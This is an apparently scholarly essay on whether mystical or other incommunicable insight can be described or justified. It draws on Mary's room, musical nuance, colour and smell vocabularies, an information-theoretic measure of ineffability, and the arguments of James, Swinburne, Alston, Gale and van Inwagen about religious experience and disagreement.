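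A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man may see someone in a mirror whose coat is on fire, think "that man's coat is on fire", and feel no alarm until he realises that he is the man. In a sense he already had the right fact in mind, but not in the first-person way that would have made him take the coat off. Similarly, Sue has read many books about cycling. She may know that a certain way of riding, the one Hannah uses, is a way to ride a bicycle, but she doesn't think of it in the practical way she would need to ride one herself.

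Critics have concentrated on the practical mode of presentation. Stanley and Williamson concede that explaining it is "quite a substantial philosophical task", and Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, objects that their entire case for it rests on the comparison with first-person thought. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, points out that for any proposition, it seems that someone could know it without knowing how to do the relevant thing. For example, a person could know that w is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. Glick argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem. According to Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, Stanley and Williamson's proposal started the present debate and has since prompted alternatives on both sides.

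An outsider can usually check whether someone knows how to do something without settling this dispute. Both sides agree that Sue's reading has not taught her to ride, and anyone can find out whether Hannah knows how by watching her. The test is harder to apply to a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt she cannot perform, but one can watch her pupils. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah also knows a truth, and anyone who can point at her can state it by saying "that is a way to ride a bicycle". The meditator's insight cannot be stated this way because there is nothing to point at.

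### What Mary gains

The look of a colour seems more private than a skill, and the most famous example is Jackson's story of Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science could ever teach about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Most people feel that she now learns what it is like to see red. As she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that she had learned a non-physical one.

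Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, list several replies. Daniel Dennett thinks the tomato can only remind Mary of something that was already available to her. Most of the others accept that she gains something but disagree about what.

If Mary learns a fact when she sees the tomato, she should be able to state it, perhaps by looking at the tomato and saying "seeing red is like this". An outsider with normal sight can be fairly confident that she has learned it, because he learned it the same way. A colour-blind outsider would have to rely on what she says and does. On Jackson's original version, even that would be no evidence, because he held that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. Mary would have gasped at the tomato whether or not it gave her any such quality. Jackson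 later abandoned the argument, largely because it is hard to see how people could know about something that has no effect on them. Likewise, if an insight makes no difference to what a claimant says about it, his words are no evidence of it.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains no fact, only the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise red. Abilities are the easiest kind of gain to check. Someone can ask her to pick out the unlabelled paint chips that match a tomato she saw yesterday, and a colour-blind person can check her choices with an instrument that measures light. Imagining is harder to test, though she could try to mix the shade from memory. It wouldn't matter that she cannot describe red, just as it doesn't matter that a cyclist cannot describe balancing.

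Earl Conee held instead that Mary becomes acquainted with red when she first sees it. She already knew every truth about red, and now she is directly aware of it. An outsider can confirm this without finding out what she knows, by establishing only that her eyes work, that she was awake and that the tomato she looked at was red. This is possible because he knows where to find red things. Nobody knows how to show someone the nature of the self, so nobody can confirm in this way that the meditator became acquainted with it.

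### Differences too fine to remember

Exact shades are a problem for the ability answer. People can see that two very similar reds differ when the samples lie side by side, but if they are shown only one of them an hour later, they cannot tell which it is. While Mary looks at one of these reds, she knows what that exact shade is like, but afterwards she cannot recognise or imagine it. She seems to have known something for a moment without gaining the abilities that Lewis and Nemirow had in mind.

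The philosopher Diana Raffman relies on a similar gap in *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), reviewed by the music theorist Justin London (1994). She thinks that knowledge of music can be ineffable in three ways. Structural ineffability arises because listeners have only limited access to how their minds represent a piece, so someone can remember the music in great detail and still be unable to get at parts of the memory. Feeling ineffability arises because nobody can know music without having heard some, and talk cannot replace the hearing. Mary's knowledge of red was incomplete for a similar reason.

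Raffman's main interest is nuance ineffability. Listeners can discriminate several hundred pitches within an octave, but when they listen to a piece of music they sort them into twelve categories, the notes of the chromatic scale. They hear a slightly flat F sharp as an out-of-tune F sharp, not as a separate note between F and F sharp. People remember and distinguish the twelve categories well, but do much worse with pitches inside a category. So a listener is aware of the exact pitch but cannot say which pitch it is, because she has not mentally classified it as a type that a word could name. Raffman thinks this is fortunate. If people had a mental category for every pitch they can hear, she writes, the melody "would vanish in a sea of fine details".

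London objects that many trained musicians can name nuances. He imagines two high-school band directors with perfect pitch. One tells the other that a note was an F sharp five cents flat (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone), and the other then knows how it sounded without having heard it. The experiments Raffman relies on often used untrained listeners, whose failure to report a nuance doesn't show that nobody could. Raffman concedes that ear training might extend what people can classify. The inability to put a nuance into words therefore seems to depend on the listener, like the taster's inability to describe her two wines.

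Several philosophers, including John McDowell and Jonas, add that even an untrained person can say "that shade of red" while looking at it. People can then agree on a name for the shade, which is probably how many colour words began. But someone who cannot recognise the shade tomorrow will need a sample to use the name correctly. She can compare the sample with the next red thing and find out if she has misnamed it, which Wittgenstein's diarist could not do.

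### Colours, smells and faces

Some languages let people describe more than others. Levinson and Majid, in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish what a language can code from what a speaker can convey indirectly. A sensation is codable if the language has an expression that is true exactly when the sensation occurs. Blue is codable in English, but Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, has no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black. A speaker might say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the listener has to guess how shallow, or whether she means colour or texture.

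In English it seems easier to describe colours than sounds, sounds than tastes, and tastes than smells. For smells, "stinky" and "fragrant" express the speaker's like or dislike, and "smells like a rose" names a source. Within vision, it is easier to describe a vase than one's grandmother's face. In 2014 Levinson and Majid were still testing whether this order holds across languages, using more than twenty, three of them sign languages, and had no systematic results to report.

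Languages vary a good deal in their words for colours, tastes and smells. They have between two and fifteen basic colour terms. Some use one word for sour and bitter, others use one word for sweet and salty, and others group the basic tastes in other ways. Some have only one abstract word for smell, while others have a dozen or more terms for classes of odour. The Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers of the Malay Peninsula, have a richer basic vocabulary for smells than English speakers do. So at least some of the difficulty English speakers have naming smells comes from English and the people who speak it. Practical interests probably explain part of the variation. The European colour vocabulary owes much to the cloth trade, and the Vatican has kept a reference set of 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s for repairing mosaics.

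Faces may be hard to describe in every language. Police forces need good descriptions of faces, so they would presumably have developed better words by now if that would help. Adults' ability to tell a man's face from a woman's is tacit knowledge of Polanyi's kind, and its accuracy can be measured. They take about 600 milliseconds and are right about 96% of the time, but researchers have not found a set of features that would let anyone else do as well.

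Levinson and Majid offer two sorts of explanation. Face recognition, which sheep also have, may be an old and closed-off part of the mind that supplies a name and little else. If so, people should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as at describing it. Alternatively, people may have the information, but language is too coarse to express it. Speakers know at most about 50,000 words, verbs relate no more than about three things at once, and no language is likely to have a word for a nose at 135 degrees to the forehead. If this second explanation is right, a person who cannot describe a face might still pick out the right nose from a tray of them.

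They also mention a limit that matters for religious claims. To learn what a word means, people need access to the thing it stands for, either directly or by working it out from other words. People can agree on "scarlet" because they can all look at the same cloth, but they can't all look at the same pain or emotion. At best, they can apply words for these based on what they themselves would feel or do in similar circumstances.

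### Counting what is lost

Ji and colleagues quantify the idea that words leave things out. They measure the richness of an experience X by its Shannon entropy, H(X), which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of its possible states X is in. If each state x has probability p(x), then H(X) is the average of −log₂ p(x). They define ineffability as the information lost when someone turns X into an output Y, such as a sentence. They write this loss as H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y), where I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share. H(X|Y) is therefore how much someone who knows Y still has left to find out about X.

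Suppose a person sees one of 1,000 equally likely shades. The richness is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. She reports the shade with one of the eleven basic colour words of English, which can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so she loses at least 6.5 bits. The loss is 6.5 bits only if the words divide the shades evenly, with about 91 shades each. If "green" covers 300 shades and each of the other ten words covers 70, the loss rises to about 6.8 bits. Adding colour words reduces the loss slowly. A speaker with two colour words loses at least about 9 bits, and a speaker with fifteen still loses at least about 6.

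If she instead hands over a card of exactly that shade, the other person knows which of the 1,000 shades she saw, provided that he can tell them apart. Words would work as well if they both owned the same numbered chart, since she could just say "417". With the Vatican's chips, a single label can carry almost 15 bits. This kind of ineffability therefore prevents description but not demonstration, and description becomes possible too once people share enough samples.

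Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, would object that a swatch also leaves things out. They think that only recreating the whole pattern of looking and responding would fully convey an experience. They estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while a person reading silently takes in about 190. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of roughly 50,000. Their objection is fair if the aim is to reproduce the whole experience, but the swatch is enough to show which shade she saw, which is all she claimed to know.

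Ji and colleagues also explain why much of the loss occurs before anyone speaks. In their model, activity in working memory follows a path X through the possible states of the brain and settles into an attractor A, a stable pattern that many paths lead to, as marbles released anywhere in a bowl end up at the bottom. Only the attractor is available for speech. Anyone who knew the path could work out the attractor, so H(A|X) = 0, but not the reverse, so H(X|A) > 0. Since H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), this means that H(A) < H(X), so the path is richer than the attractor. A verbal message M depends only on A, so it cannot restore the information lost between X and A. If S is the conscious experience, then H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A), meaning that the message leaves at least as much uncertainty about the experience as the attractor does.

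The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that experience is richer than memory. The strict inequality is about brain activity, and the model doesn't specify how much of that activity is conscious. If people were conscious only of the attractor, they would lose nothing until they spoke. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people who were briefly shown a grid of letters could report any row of about four letters that he asked for, but then couldn't report the other rows. They said they had seen more letters than they could report. They must have briefly held the whole grid in some form, but researchers still disagree about whether they were conscious of all of it.

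For communication between two people, Ji and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given state. If Bob thought about Beethoven whenever Alice talked about tennis, his thoughts would perfectly predict hers, so the loss measured by entropy would be zero even though he had hardly understood her. With Kolmogorov complexity, they prove an upper limit on how ineffable Alice's experience is to Bob. Apart from a constant, the limit is the information missing from her message plus the length of the shortest program that would turn a description of Bob's brain into one of Alice's. The limit is lower when the two are more alike.

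They apply this to Mary. Knowing how a brain should respond to red does not make one's own brain respond that way, so an account of red that would satisfy a sighted listener would still not let Mary know what red is like. They think this is closest to the view of Lewis and Nemirow. They also infer that if Alice's experience of colour is highly ineffable to Mary, their brains must differ greatly. This does not quite follow, because a vague message would also raise the ceiling on ineffability.

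On their measure, every experience can in principle be described, even to a listener who starts out knowing nothing, because any state has some finite description. But the model assumes this from the start by treating brain states as finite strings of bits. A mystic who believes in absolute ineffability would reject that assumption, so the model can't be used to refute him.

### Whether mystical insight is like this

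If the meditator's insight were ineffable because it had too much detail, he would be in the same position as a person who has seen shade 417. Symonds's trances don't fit this explanation. An experience of nothing but a bare Self has so little in it that it should be one of the easiest to describe, and one sentence does describe it fairly well.

Fine detail also does not explain why such states seem important. Jonas reports Roger Scruton's objection to Raffman that tonal music is everywhere but the sense of an ineffable meaning is rare. Every performance is full of nuances, yet most performances do not make listeners feel that they have understood something. The lost 6.5 bits concern which shade a person saw, and recovering them would not settle any question about the universe. Stephen Davies thinks that music gives listeners more detail than words can specify, but warns against concluding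 that it conveys ineffable truths.

Mary is a better comparison. Symonds's friends may have failed to understand him because their brains had never been in a state like his, just as the brain of a person blind from birth has never been in the state of seeing red. Scruton gives the similar example of Siegfried, who has never felt fear but knows how other people describe it. Scruton thinks that Siegfried could come to know fear by imagining his way into a frightened person's face and gestures, without learning any new proposition. In the same way, the meditator's friends might understand better from his manner what the retreat was like for him, but they would not learn whether he was right about the self.

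Mary also has an advantage over the meditator, because the people she meets outside the room have all seen red and know what she has gained. The meditator is like someone who has left the room and come back to talk to people who are still inside. They need not dismiss him for that. Blind people have excellent reason to believe that sighted people know something they don't, because sighted people keep telling them, correctly, that a car is coming or that it has started to get dark, and nobody has to explain red to them first. The meditator's friends could come to trust him in the same way, but so far he has told them nothing they could check.

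## The view that an insight can justify its owner and nobody else

William James ends his discussion of mysticism in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) with three conclusions. Well-developed mystical states usually are, and have the right to be, absolutely authoritative for the people who have them. Nobody else has a duty to accept uncritically what those states reveal. Mystical states also show that ordinary consciousness, which relies on the senses and the understanding, is only one kind of consciousness and therefore not the sole authority on what people may believe. The meditator can therefore reasonably go on believing that he has seen the nature of the self while his sister reasonably goes on doubting it.

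James argues for the first conclusion by saying that mystics have the same sort of evidence as everyone else. People believe in the table in front of them because their senses present it to them, and mystical experience is just as direct for those who have it. He adds that we can throw a mystic into a prison or a madhouse without changing his mind. But this only shows that mystics are stubborn, and so are people with paranoid delusions. James describes paranoia as a sort of religious mysticism turned upside down, in which small events seem just as important but their meanings are dreadful. He concludes that outsiders must sift and test whatever comes from that region of the mind. It is hard to see why mystics should not have to do the same. If certainty gives the paranoiac no right to his belief, the mystic's right to hers must rest on something other than certainty.

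James's third conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He says mystics offer "hypotheses" that other people may ignore but cannot refute. Ayer would have replied that a claim nobody could refute isn't a hypothesis. James can fairly claim only that ordinary experience does not rule out a wider world.

### Trusting how things seem

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne's reason for trusting the mystic does not depend on how certain she feels. *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism* (Jäger, 2017) quotes his principle of credulity: in the absence of special considerations, "what one seems to perceive is probably so". Philosophers with no apparent interest in defending religion, such as James Pryor and Michael Huemer, hold similar principles about perception, partly because someone who refused to trust her eyes until she had proof that they worked could never begin to learn from them.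 The paranoiac is entitled to the same initial trust, but he soon meets defeating evidence, for instance when he sees the neighbours eat the food he thought they had poisoned.

Swinburne's wording covers someone to whom something, such as God, seems to be present. It fits the meditator less well if his insight is that there is no self, because he is reporting an absence. Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if one would have found it had it been there.

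Swinburne thinks that a religious experience can also justify belief in people who did not have it. Imperfect Cognitions' *The Epistemology of Religious Testimony* (2015) explains that he admits the public evidence for God is too weak to move an unbeliever. The unbeliever needs evidence from religious experience, but if it had to be her own, Swinburne would persuade only people who had already had one. So he adds a principle of testimony, that people should believe what others tell them about their experiences unless there are signs of deceit or delusion. His reason, which The Underground Thomist quotes, is that without such trust we would know almost no history, geography or science. James left outsiders free to ignore the mystic, but under both of Swinburne's principles they should think it probable that she had the experience she reports and that things are as they seemed to her.

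On Swinburne's account, the only serious defeater for the evidence of religious experience would be good reason to think, on all the other evidence, that God very probably does not exist. He therefore argues first that the existence of an orderly universe with conscious beings makes God's existence about as likely as not, and then that religious experiences make it more likely than not.

Winfried Löffler objects that Swinburne's arithmetic can make God's existence so probable on the public evidence that religious experience has almost nothing to add. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the probability that God exists given the public evidence is a/(a + b). Here a is the prior probability that God exists multiplied by the probability of the evidence if he does, and b is the probability that God does not exist and the evidence occurs anyway. If both factors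 of a are 0.01, a is 0.0001. If b is also 0.0001, the result is 0.5. But Swinburne says that b is very much smaller than the prior probability of God, and if b is 0.000001, the result is 0.99. Swinburne can avoid this by choosing figures that give a result near 0.5, but Jäger finds little independent argument for them.

Jäger's own objection, which he adapts from Roger White, applies to the owner of an insight as well. Suppose that before his retreat the meditator thinks it 40% likely that the self is an illusion. He also thinks the retreat has a 90% chance of giving him a strong impression of this if it is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. He therefore starts with a 30% probability (0.6 × 0.5) of getting a false impression. Once he has the impression, the probability that the self is an illusion rises from 40% to about 55% (0.36/0.66). But the probability that the retreat has fooled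 him also rises, from 30% to about 45% (0.30/0.66), because being fooled would involve having this same impression.

Jäger thinks this is a problem for Swinburne, because an experience that justified a belief should also justify rejecting rival explanations of the experience. The example supports a weaker conclusion. The meditator's experience did support his insight, but how confident it should make him depends on how easily he thinks such experiences can mislead, and he can't learn that from the experience.

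### Ways of forming beliefs

William Alston's defence, in *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God*, concerns whole ways of forming beliefs, which he calls doxastic practices. A practice turns an input, such as a visual experience, into a belief, such as that there is a dog in the garden. It also includes checks that can override the belief. A person who seems to see an elephant in the garden may reject the belief because no elephant could have been there. Remembering, introspecting and reasoning are other practices, and people master all of them long before they think about whether they are reliable.

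Some practices are easy to check. Alston's examples are reading a mercury thermometer and recognising a wine's vintage by taste, since there are other ways to find out the temperature and the year. But nobody can check sense perception as a whole in this way, because any check would use the senses. Alston argues that success in predicting and controlling nature doesn't provide an independent check either, because people use their senses to find out whether the predictions came true. "We aren't informed of this by an angel," he writes. If circular checks were allowed, every practice would score 100%, because each belief would be tested against itself. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning can't be checked independently either.

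People must therefore start by trusting either all such basic practices or none, and they can't stop using all of them. Alston concludes that it is rational to trust any socially established practice until there is reason to think it unreliable. A practice can lose this trust if its results keep contradicting one another, or if they contradict those of a better-established practice. It can also gain what Alston calls self-support by succeeding when judged by its own standards. Sense perception does this because the predictions people base on it seem to come true, whereas reading tea leaves fails even by its own standards.

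He then applies this to Christians who form beliefs about God, for example that God is strengthening them, from what they take to be direct awareness of him. Their practice has its own checks, chiefly scripture and doctrine. It also supports itself, because its members often feel they have gained the spiritual growth it promises. A Christian may therefore trust the practice, even though she cannot prove to outsiders that it is reliable.

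Alston's defense protects fewer people than James's did. It covers only those whose insight belongs to an established practice, so a meditator trained in an old Buddhist lineage could appeal to it, but J. A. Symonds, whose trances simply came over him, could not. The beliefs Alston defends can also be put into words, even though their basis cannot.

Jonathan Kvanvig, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that Alston uses "rational" too loosely, and others question the step from "it is practically rational to take part in this practice" to "it is rational to believe that this practice is reliable". A hiker in fog with only an old map does well to follow it, but having no other map is no reason to think this one accurate. Alston answers that he turned to practical rationality only because every direct attempt to show that our basic sources of belief are reliable is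 circular. That is a fair reason for turning to it, but it doesn't show that the practice is reliable. The hiker would have reason to trust the map if it kept matching the ground, and critics say that mystical experience allows no comparable check.

### Whether anyone can cross-check a mystic

If someone says she heard a lorry go past in the night, other people can look for tyre marks, ask the neighbours and check whether the sound could have reached her bedroom. Evan Fales holds that such cross-checking is essential to any successful way of perceiving things, and that it is missing when the supposed cause is supernatural. C. B. Martin concluded in 1955 that "I have experienced God" is very close to "I seem to see a piece of paper", a remark about the speaker that leaves open whether the paper is there.

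Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, lists three tests for sense perceptions. Other normal observers in the same conditions should agree, predictions should come true, and the object should have caused the experience in the right way. Gale argues that none of these tests applies to experiences of God, who appears to whom he chooses and by no known mechanism. Unlike Ayer, he accepts that a sentence can be meaningful even if nobody could verify it, but he denies that an experience can justify beliefs about the world if nobody could verify beliefs of that kind.

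Alston (1994), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that "verify" only means "show to be true", and that mystical communities have their own tests, such as agreement with doctrine and growth in holiness. In *Precis of Perceiving God* (1994), he accuses critics who insist on the tests for sense perception of "epistemic imperialism", which is judging one practice by the rules of another. Nature is regular enough to make strict tests possible, but God, as mystics describe him, is not, so we would expect such tests to be lacking even if mystics were right. Gale replies that explaining why the experiences fail a test does not help them pass it.

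Alston and Gale each have a point. Alston shows that missing tests are not evidence against the mystic, since they would be missing whether or not her insight was real. But without them she has less evidence in her favour than a person who saw a lorry. Alston accepts that Christian mystical practice is epistemically inferior to sense perception in this respect, but denies that the gap is wide enough to matter. Neither he nor Gale has a way of measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alston some support by observing that networks of confirming evidence support our beliefs about physical objects far more heavily than those beliefs need. A belief could therefore have much less support and still have enough.

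Gale also argues that nobody could establish from the experiences alone whether two mystics had met one God or two similar beings. People can tell a thing from its exact double because the two are in different places, but God has no place. Alston compares recognising God to recognising a friend's house. Other houses may look just like it, but one relies on knowing that there isn't another in the neighbourhood. The comparison is weak because that knowledge depends on location, which Gale says is missing in God's case. Jerome Gellman's reply is better. He points out that people settle what a physical object is and where it is together, in a single practice of identification, and he sees no reason why a religious practice could not identify God by criteria of its own. This leaves open whether any of those criteria are good.

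William Rowe's objection is the hardest to answer. If God may reveal himself to one person and not to another beside her, the second person's experiencing nothing does not count against the first person's experience. But then nobody can tell when an experience of God is a delusion, and Rowe infers that nobody can tell when one is genuine either. In terms of probability, if a second person's report of nothing is no evidence against the experience, her report of the same experience can't be evidence for it. At least one of Alston's own tests survives this objection, since a life that got much worse after a supposed revelation would count against the revelation.

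Rowe's objection depends on God choosing whom to appear to. The nature of the self makes no such choice, so if the meditator has really seen it, other people who look in the same way ought to see it too. Their agreement would be some evidence for his claim, but if they didn't see it, he couldn't reply, as a theist could, that it chose not to appear to them. Gale's doubts are also less of a problem for him. Gale argues that experiences of God resemble pains and after-images, which tell people only about their own states of mind. The meditator could accept that, since he wanted to learn about his own mind, as long as he drew no conclusions about anybody else's.

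The difficulty of checking mystical experiences also partly explains why mystics struggle to describe them. Alston suggests that mystics lack a shared vocabulary because nobody can produce the experiences at will, so a community has no occasion to agree on what a word for one of them means.

### Van Inwagen's dilemma

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen argues that nearly everyone, not only mystics, needs insight that its owner cannot pass on. He disagrees with David Lewis about free will even though Lewis understands all his arguments. Unlike Lewis, he also thinks that unrealised possibilities are not physical objects and that human beings are not extended in time as they are in space. His best guess is that he has some philosophical insight that is "somehow denied to Lewis", and that it must be incommunicable, because he has done all he can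 to communicate it. He is not attached to this guess. He is confident only that there is some good answer to how he can be justified, because otherwise philosophers would have to suspend judgement on every important thesis in their subject, and he knows of none who does.

Politics is much the same. Learned and honest people who know the same facts disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime or whether a weak army invites war, and few of them give up their opinions because of it. Van Inwagen finds the pattern in science too. Stringer and Wolpoff, two leading experts on the Neanderthals, drew opposite conclusions about the history of human evolution from the same fossils, and prominent physicists contradicted one another about whether superstring theory would succeed.

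The target of all this is the habit of applying W. K. Clifford's principle, the rule against believing on insufficient evidence, only to religion. Van Inwagen points out that philosophers who think Marxism and Freudianism are nonsense never accuse Marx or Freud of violating it. He suspects them of a double standard and asks what they mean by "evidence":

1. If evidence has to be public, such as photographs, meter readings and printed arguments, then it doesn't support most philosophical and political beliefs. If it did, the competent people who have all examined it would mostly agree.
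2. If evidence can include incommunicable insight, some philosophical and political beliefs may be justified after all. But then nobody can be sure that no religious believers have an insight that justifies theirs.

On either reading, religion is no worse off than the critic's own opinions. Van Inwagen does not claim that any religious belief is justified, or that Clifford's principle is false. He also leaves open whether the evidence counts against some religious beliefs, as many people think suffering counts against a loving and all-powerful God. He says anyone who thinks it does should set Clifford aside and argue from that evidence.

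A critic could question the first horn, since people sometimes misjudge good public evidence and so fail to agree. Many mathematically trained people at first rejected the correct answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, about whether to switch doors in a game show, although the proof was short and available to anyone. But they later accepted it, and van Inwagen could fairly ask why philosophers have not reached agreement about free will after several hundred years of argument.

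The second horn is weaker in politics than in philosophy. If a supporter and an opponent of capital punishment are both sure, at most one of them has an insight, and something else, perhaps upbringing or loyalty, must explain the other's certainty. That sort of explanation is then available for both. The dilemma still works against a critic who holds firm political opinions and dismisses the meditator merely for being unable to produce public evidence, though the critic can escape it by giving up those opinions.

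### What Lewis could say

Lewis could equally explain the disagreement by an insight of his own that van Inwagen somehow lacks. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* on Overcoming Bias, calls van Inwagen's position a clear case of bias. He thinks people in this situation should admit their case is weak, or at least be much less certain. He also mentions Phillip Bricker, who rejects Lewis's view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Bricker writes, "The light of reason, I simply conclude, shines on me and not on them," though he grants that he has no argument that would force his opponents to agree.

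Hanson treats Lewis as cleverer than van Inwagen, but a commenter corrects him. Van Inwagen called Lewis formidable but never conceded that Lewis was better. The two are equal by every outward measure, so the warning could as easily have been about disagreeing with van Inwagen.

Even if van Inwagen and Lewis are equally reliable, their disagreement cancels the support that van Inwagen's insight gives him. Suppose that when either philosopher has a strong sense of insight on a yes-or-no question, he is right 80% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. Van Inwagen, who was undecided before, has such a sense and becomes 80% confident. Then he learns that Lewis has an equally strong sense of the opposite. The probability that van Inwagen is right and Lewis wrong (0.8 × 0.2) equals the probability of the reverse (0.2 × 0.8), so his confidence should fall to 50%. If he had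 reason to think himself right 90% of the time and Lewis 80%, it would fall only to about 69%. To stay above 50%, then, he needs a reason to think himself more reliable than Lewis. The insight itself can't provide one, since Lewis feels just as sure.

One of the two main ways to resist this result is to say that the positions differ even though they look alike from outside. A sober man and a drunk man may both insist that they are sober, and the sober man need not become unsure because the drunk one sounds as confident. If van Inwagen really has an insight, perhaps he is like the sober man. But the sober man can also check by remembering what he drank and walking in a straight line. Van Inwagen has only the sense of insight to go on, so he can't rule out that he is like the drunk man.

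In the other reply, the contributor to Overcoming Bias who argues on van Inwagen's behalf supposes that each philosopher's evidence includes states that are either real insights or errors he can't distinguish from insights. Each has examined everything he knows to be relevant, and nothing the other has said has exposed a mistake. So both are justified by the evidence they have, and they can reasonably disagree. The argument seems sound before they meet, but afterwards each has new evidence, because he has learned that someone as able as himself has a state that feels the same and supports the opposite view.

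The contributor denies that another philosopher's disagreement is the right kind of evidence. His example is how a thing that changes shape lasts through time. Lewis thinks it consists of successive parts, one bent and another straight, because of his view of what shapes and other intrinsic properties are. The fact that van Inwagen disagrees gives no information about intrinsic properties, so adding it as a premise to either man's argument would leave it there "as an idle cog".

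The disagreement is evidence about how reliable the philosophers are, though not about shapes. If two people add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals, both should check their sums, even though their disagreement is no part of the arithmetic. The philosophers have already checked their judgments many times and still disagree. That may be a reason to suspect that they are bad at this kind of judgment, but it gives neither of them a reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

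### Rival insights

The mystic faces many more rivals than van Inwagen does. James first wrote as though mystics broadly agreed, and said that their agreement was the most they could offer outsiders, but he then admitted that he had oversimplified. Some Christian mystics were ascetic and others self-indulgent, the great Spanish mystics were not pantheists, and of the Indian schools Sankhya is dualistic and Vedanta monistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a disagreement about the self. Some traditions find that each person is an eternal soul independent of everything else, some that the soul is in constant contact with a god, and some that there is no self at all. At most one of these can be right, so most mystics who made specific claims about the self were wrong, however sure they felt.

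Alston admits that this is the objection he can't simply dismiss as a double standard, and he addresses it in its hardest form, in which nothing outside the religions favours any of them. He compares the Christian to a witness to a car accident who learns that other witnesses saw something different. The witness ought to lose confidence unless she had the better view. But Alston thinks she lacks something she could in principle get, because everyone knows what would settle the dispute, such as better-placed witnesses or evidence that somebody was distracted. Nobody knows what a neutral proof that Christian experience is reliable would look like, so he thinks the lack of one does little to weaken the Christian's position.

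Alston supports this with an imaginary case. Some cultures see the world as a continuous medium, thicker in some places than elsewhere, other cultures see it as a stream of momentary events, and we see separate objects. All three groups get around equally well and have equally good physics. Alston thinks that we should "sit tight" and go on seeing objects, and that Christians, Muslims and Buddhists should likewise go on as before.

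It seems odd that people should be less troubled by a disagreement because they can't settle it. If the car had burned, the road had been resurfaced and no other witness could ever turn up, the two witnesses would still know that one of them was wrong and that neither had the better view. They would have no more right to be confident than before. The imaginary cultures also help Alston less than he thinks. Each has good reason to keep seeing as it does, but not to think that the other two are mistaken, and a Christian who believes that God became man has to think that Muslims are mistaken about it. If at most one of three rival practices is reliable and nothing favours any of them, the probability that one's own is reliable is at most a third. That might be enough to justify continuing to pray, but it is not enough to justify belief.

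Alston concedes that mystics would be entitled to more confidence if they all gave the same account, and that religious diversity lowers a Christian's justification, though he sees no way to say how much. He still thinks enough justification remains to make it rational for the Christian to carry on, and that a thoughtful Christian should meanwhile search for common ground for settling the disagreement.

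Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, admires Alston's theory and defends it with a different argument. As Alston reports it, a disagreement about what people see normally shows that somebody's eyesight or attention has failed, but philosophers can be excellent at philosophy while disagreeing with one another, and religion is more like philosophy. Alston instead concludes from the comparison that so much disagreement shows philosophers' methods are not very reliable, though nobody thinks it irrational to do philosophy as well as one can. Alston also warns that what "feels right" has turned out false too often to be a strong sign of truth. This makes the philosopher's position seem more tolerable, since one can work on a thesis for years, defend it in print and think it the best available while giving it no better than even odds of being true, but such a position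 falls far short of the absolute authority James describes.

Some people try to remove the conflict instead. John Hick proposes that the religions have different pictures of one reality, each good enough to live by but none accurate. Caroline Franks Davis argues that all mystics really experience a loving presence. Her view implies that followers of Shankara, the Indian philosopher who held that only an impersonal Brahman is real, have misunderstood their own experiences, and those followers say the same about Christians. Anyone who reconciles the traditions this way gives up the rule that things are probably as they seem to the person having the experience, at least for the mystics they correct.

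Many mystics never relied on that rule. Teresa of Avila, a Spanish nun, gave her own visions less authority than James would have allowed. She thought an experience might come from God or from the Devil, and wanted it confirmed by scripture, by her church superiors and by its effects on her conduct.

An insight with less content conflicts with fewer others. James thought that the mystical feeling of enlargement and union has no intellectual content of its own and can be combined with almost any philosophy that has room for it. If so, the meditator could keep the part of his insight that he shares with the yogi, who came out of a similar discipline sure of an eternal soul. Both might say that for a while they lost the ordinary sense of being a particular person, and that losing it mattered less than they had expected. Neither has to give that up on hearing from the other. But the meditator's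 sister accepted all along that something like this had happened to him and doubted only what he said it proved about the self, and he now has to answer the yogi on that point too.

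## The view that only trained people can check

The meditator and the yogi disagree about the self, but both could tell the meditator's sister that she cannot judge between them because she has not done the training. Specialists often say this sort of thing. A proof convinces only people who can read it. A student looking down a microscope for the first time sees grey smears and her own eyelashes, and someone has to teach her which smear is a cell nucleus. Proofs and nuclei are still public among people who have learned to look, and anyone else can try to learn. If insight is public in the same way, the sister's failure to see it is no more evidence against it than the student's first look is evidence against the nucleus.

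The comparison with mathematics does not help the philosopher. People who learn to read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes almost never reject it, but van Inwagen and Lewis had as much training as philosophy offers and still disagreed. The taster hardly needs the comparison, since someone with no palate can see whether she picks out the odd glass. It matters most to the meditator, who has not yet put his insight into words for his friends or offered them a test.

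### Sciences inside altered states

The American psychologist Charles Tart gave the idea its most detailed form in *States of Consciousness and State-Specific Sciences* (1972), which proposed that trained people should practise science while in altered states, such as meditation or LSD intoxication. They would learn to enter a state, agree that they had all reached it, and observe and theorise from within it. Tart thought they could still follow four rules of ordinary science.

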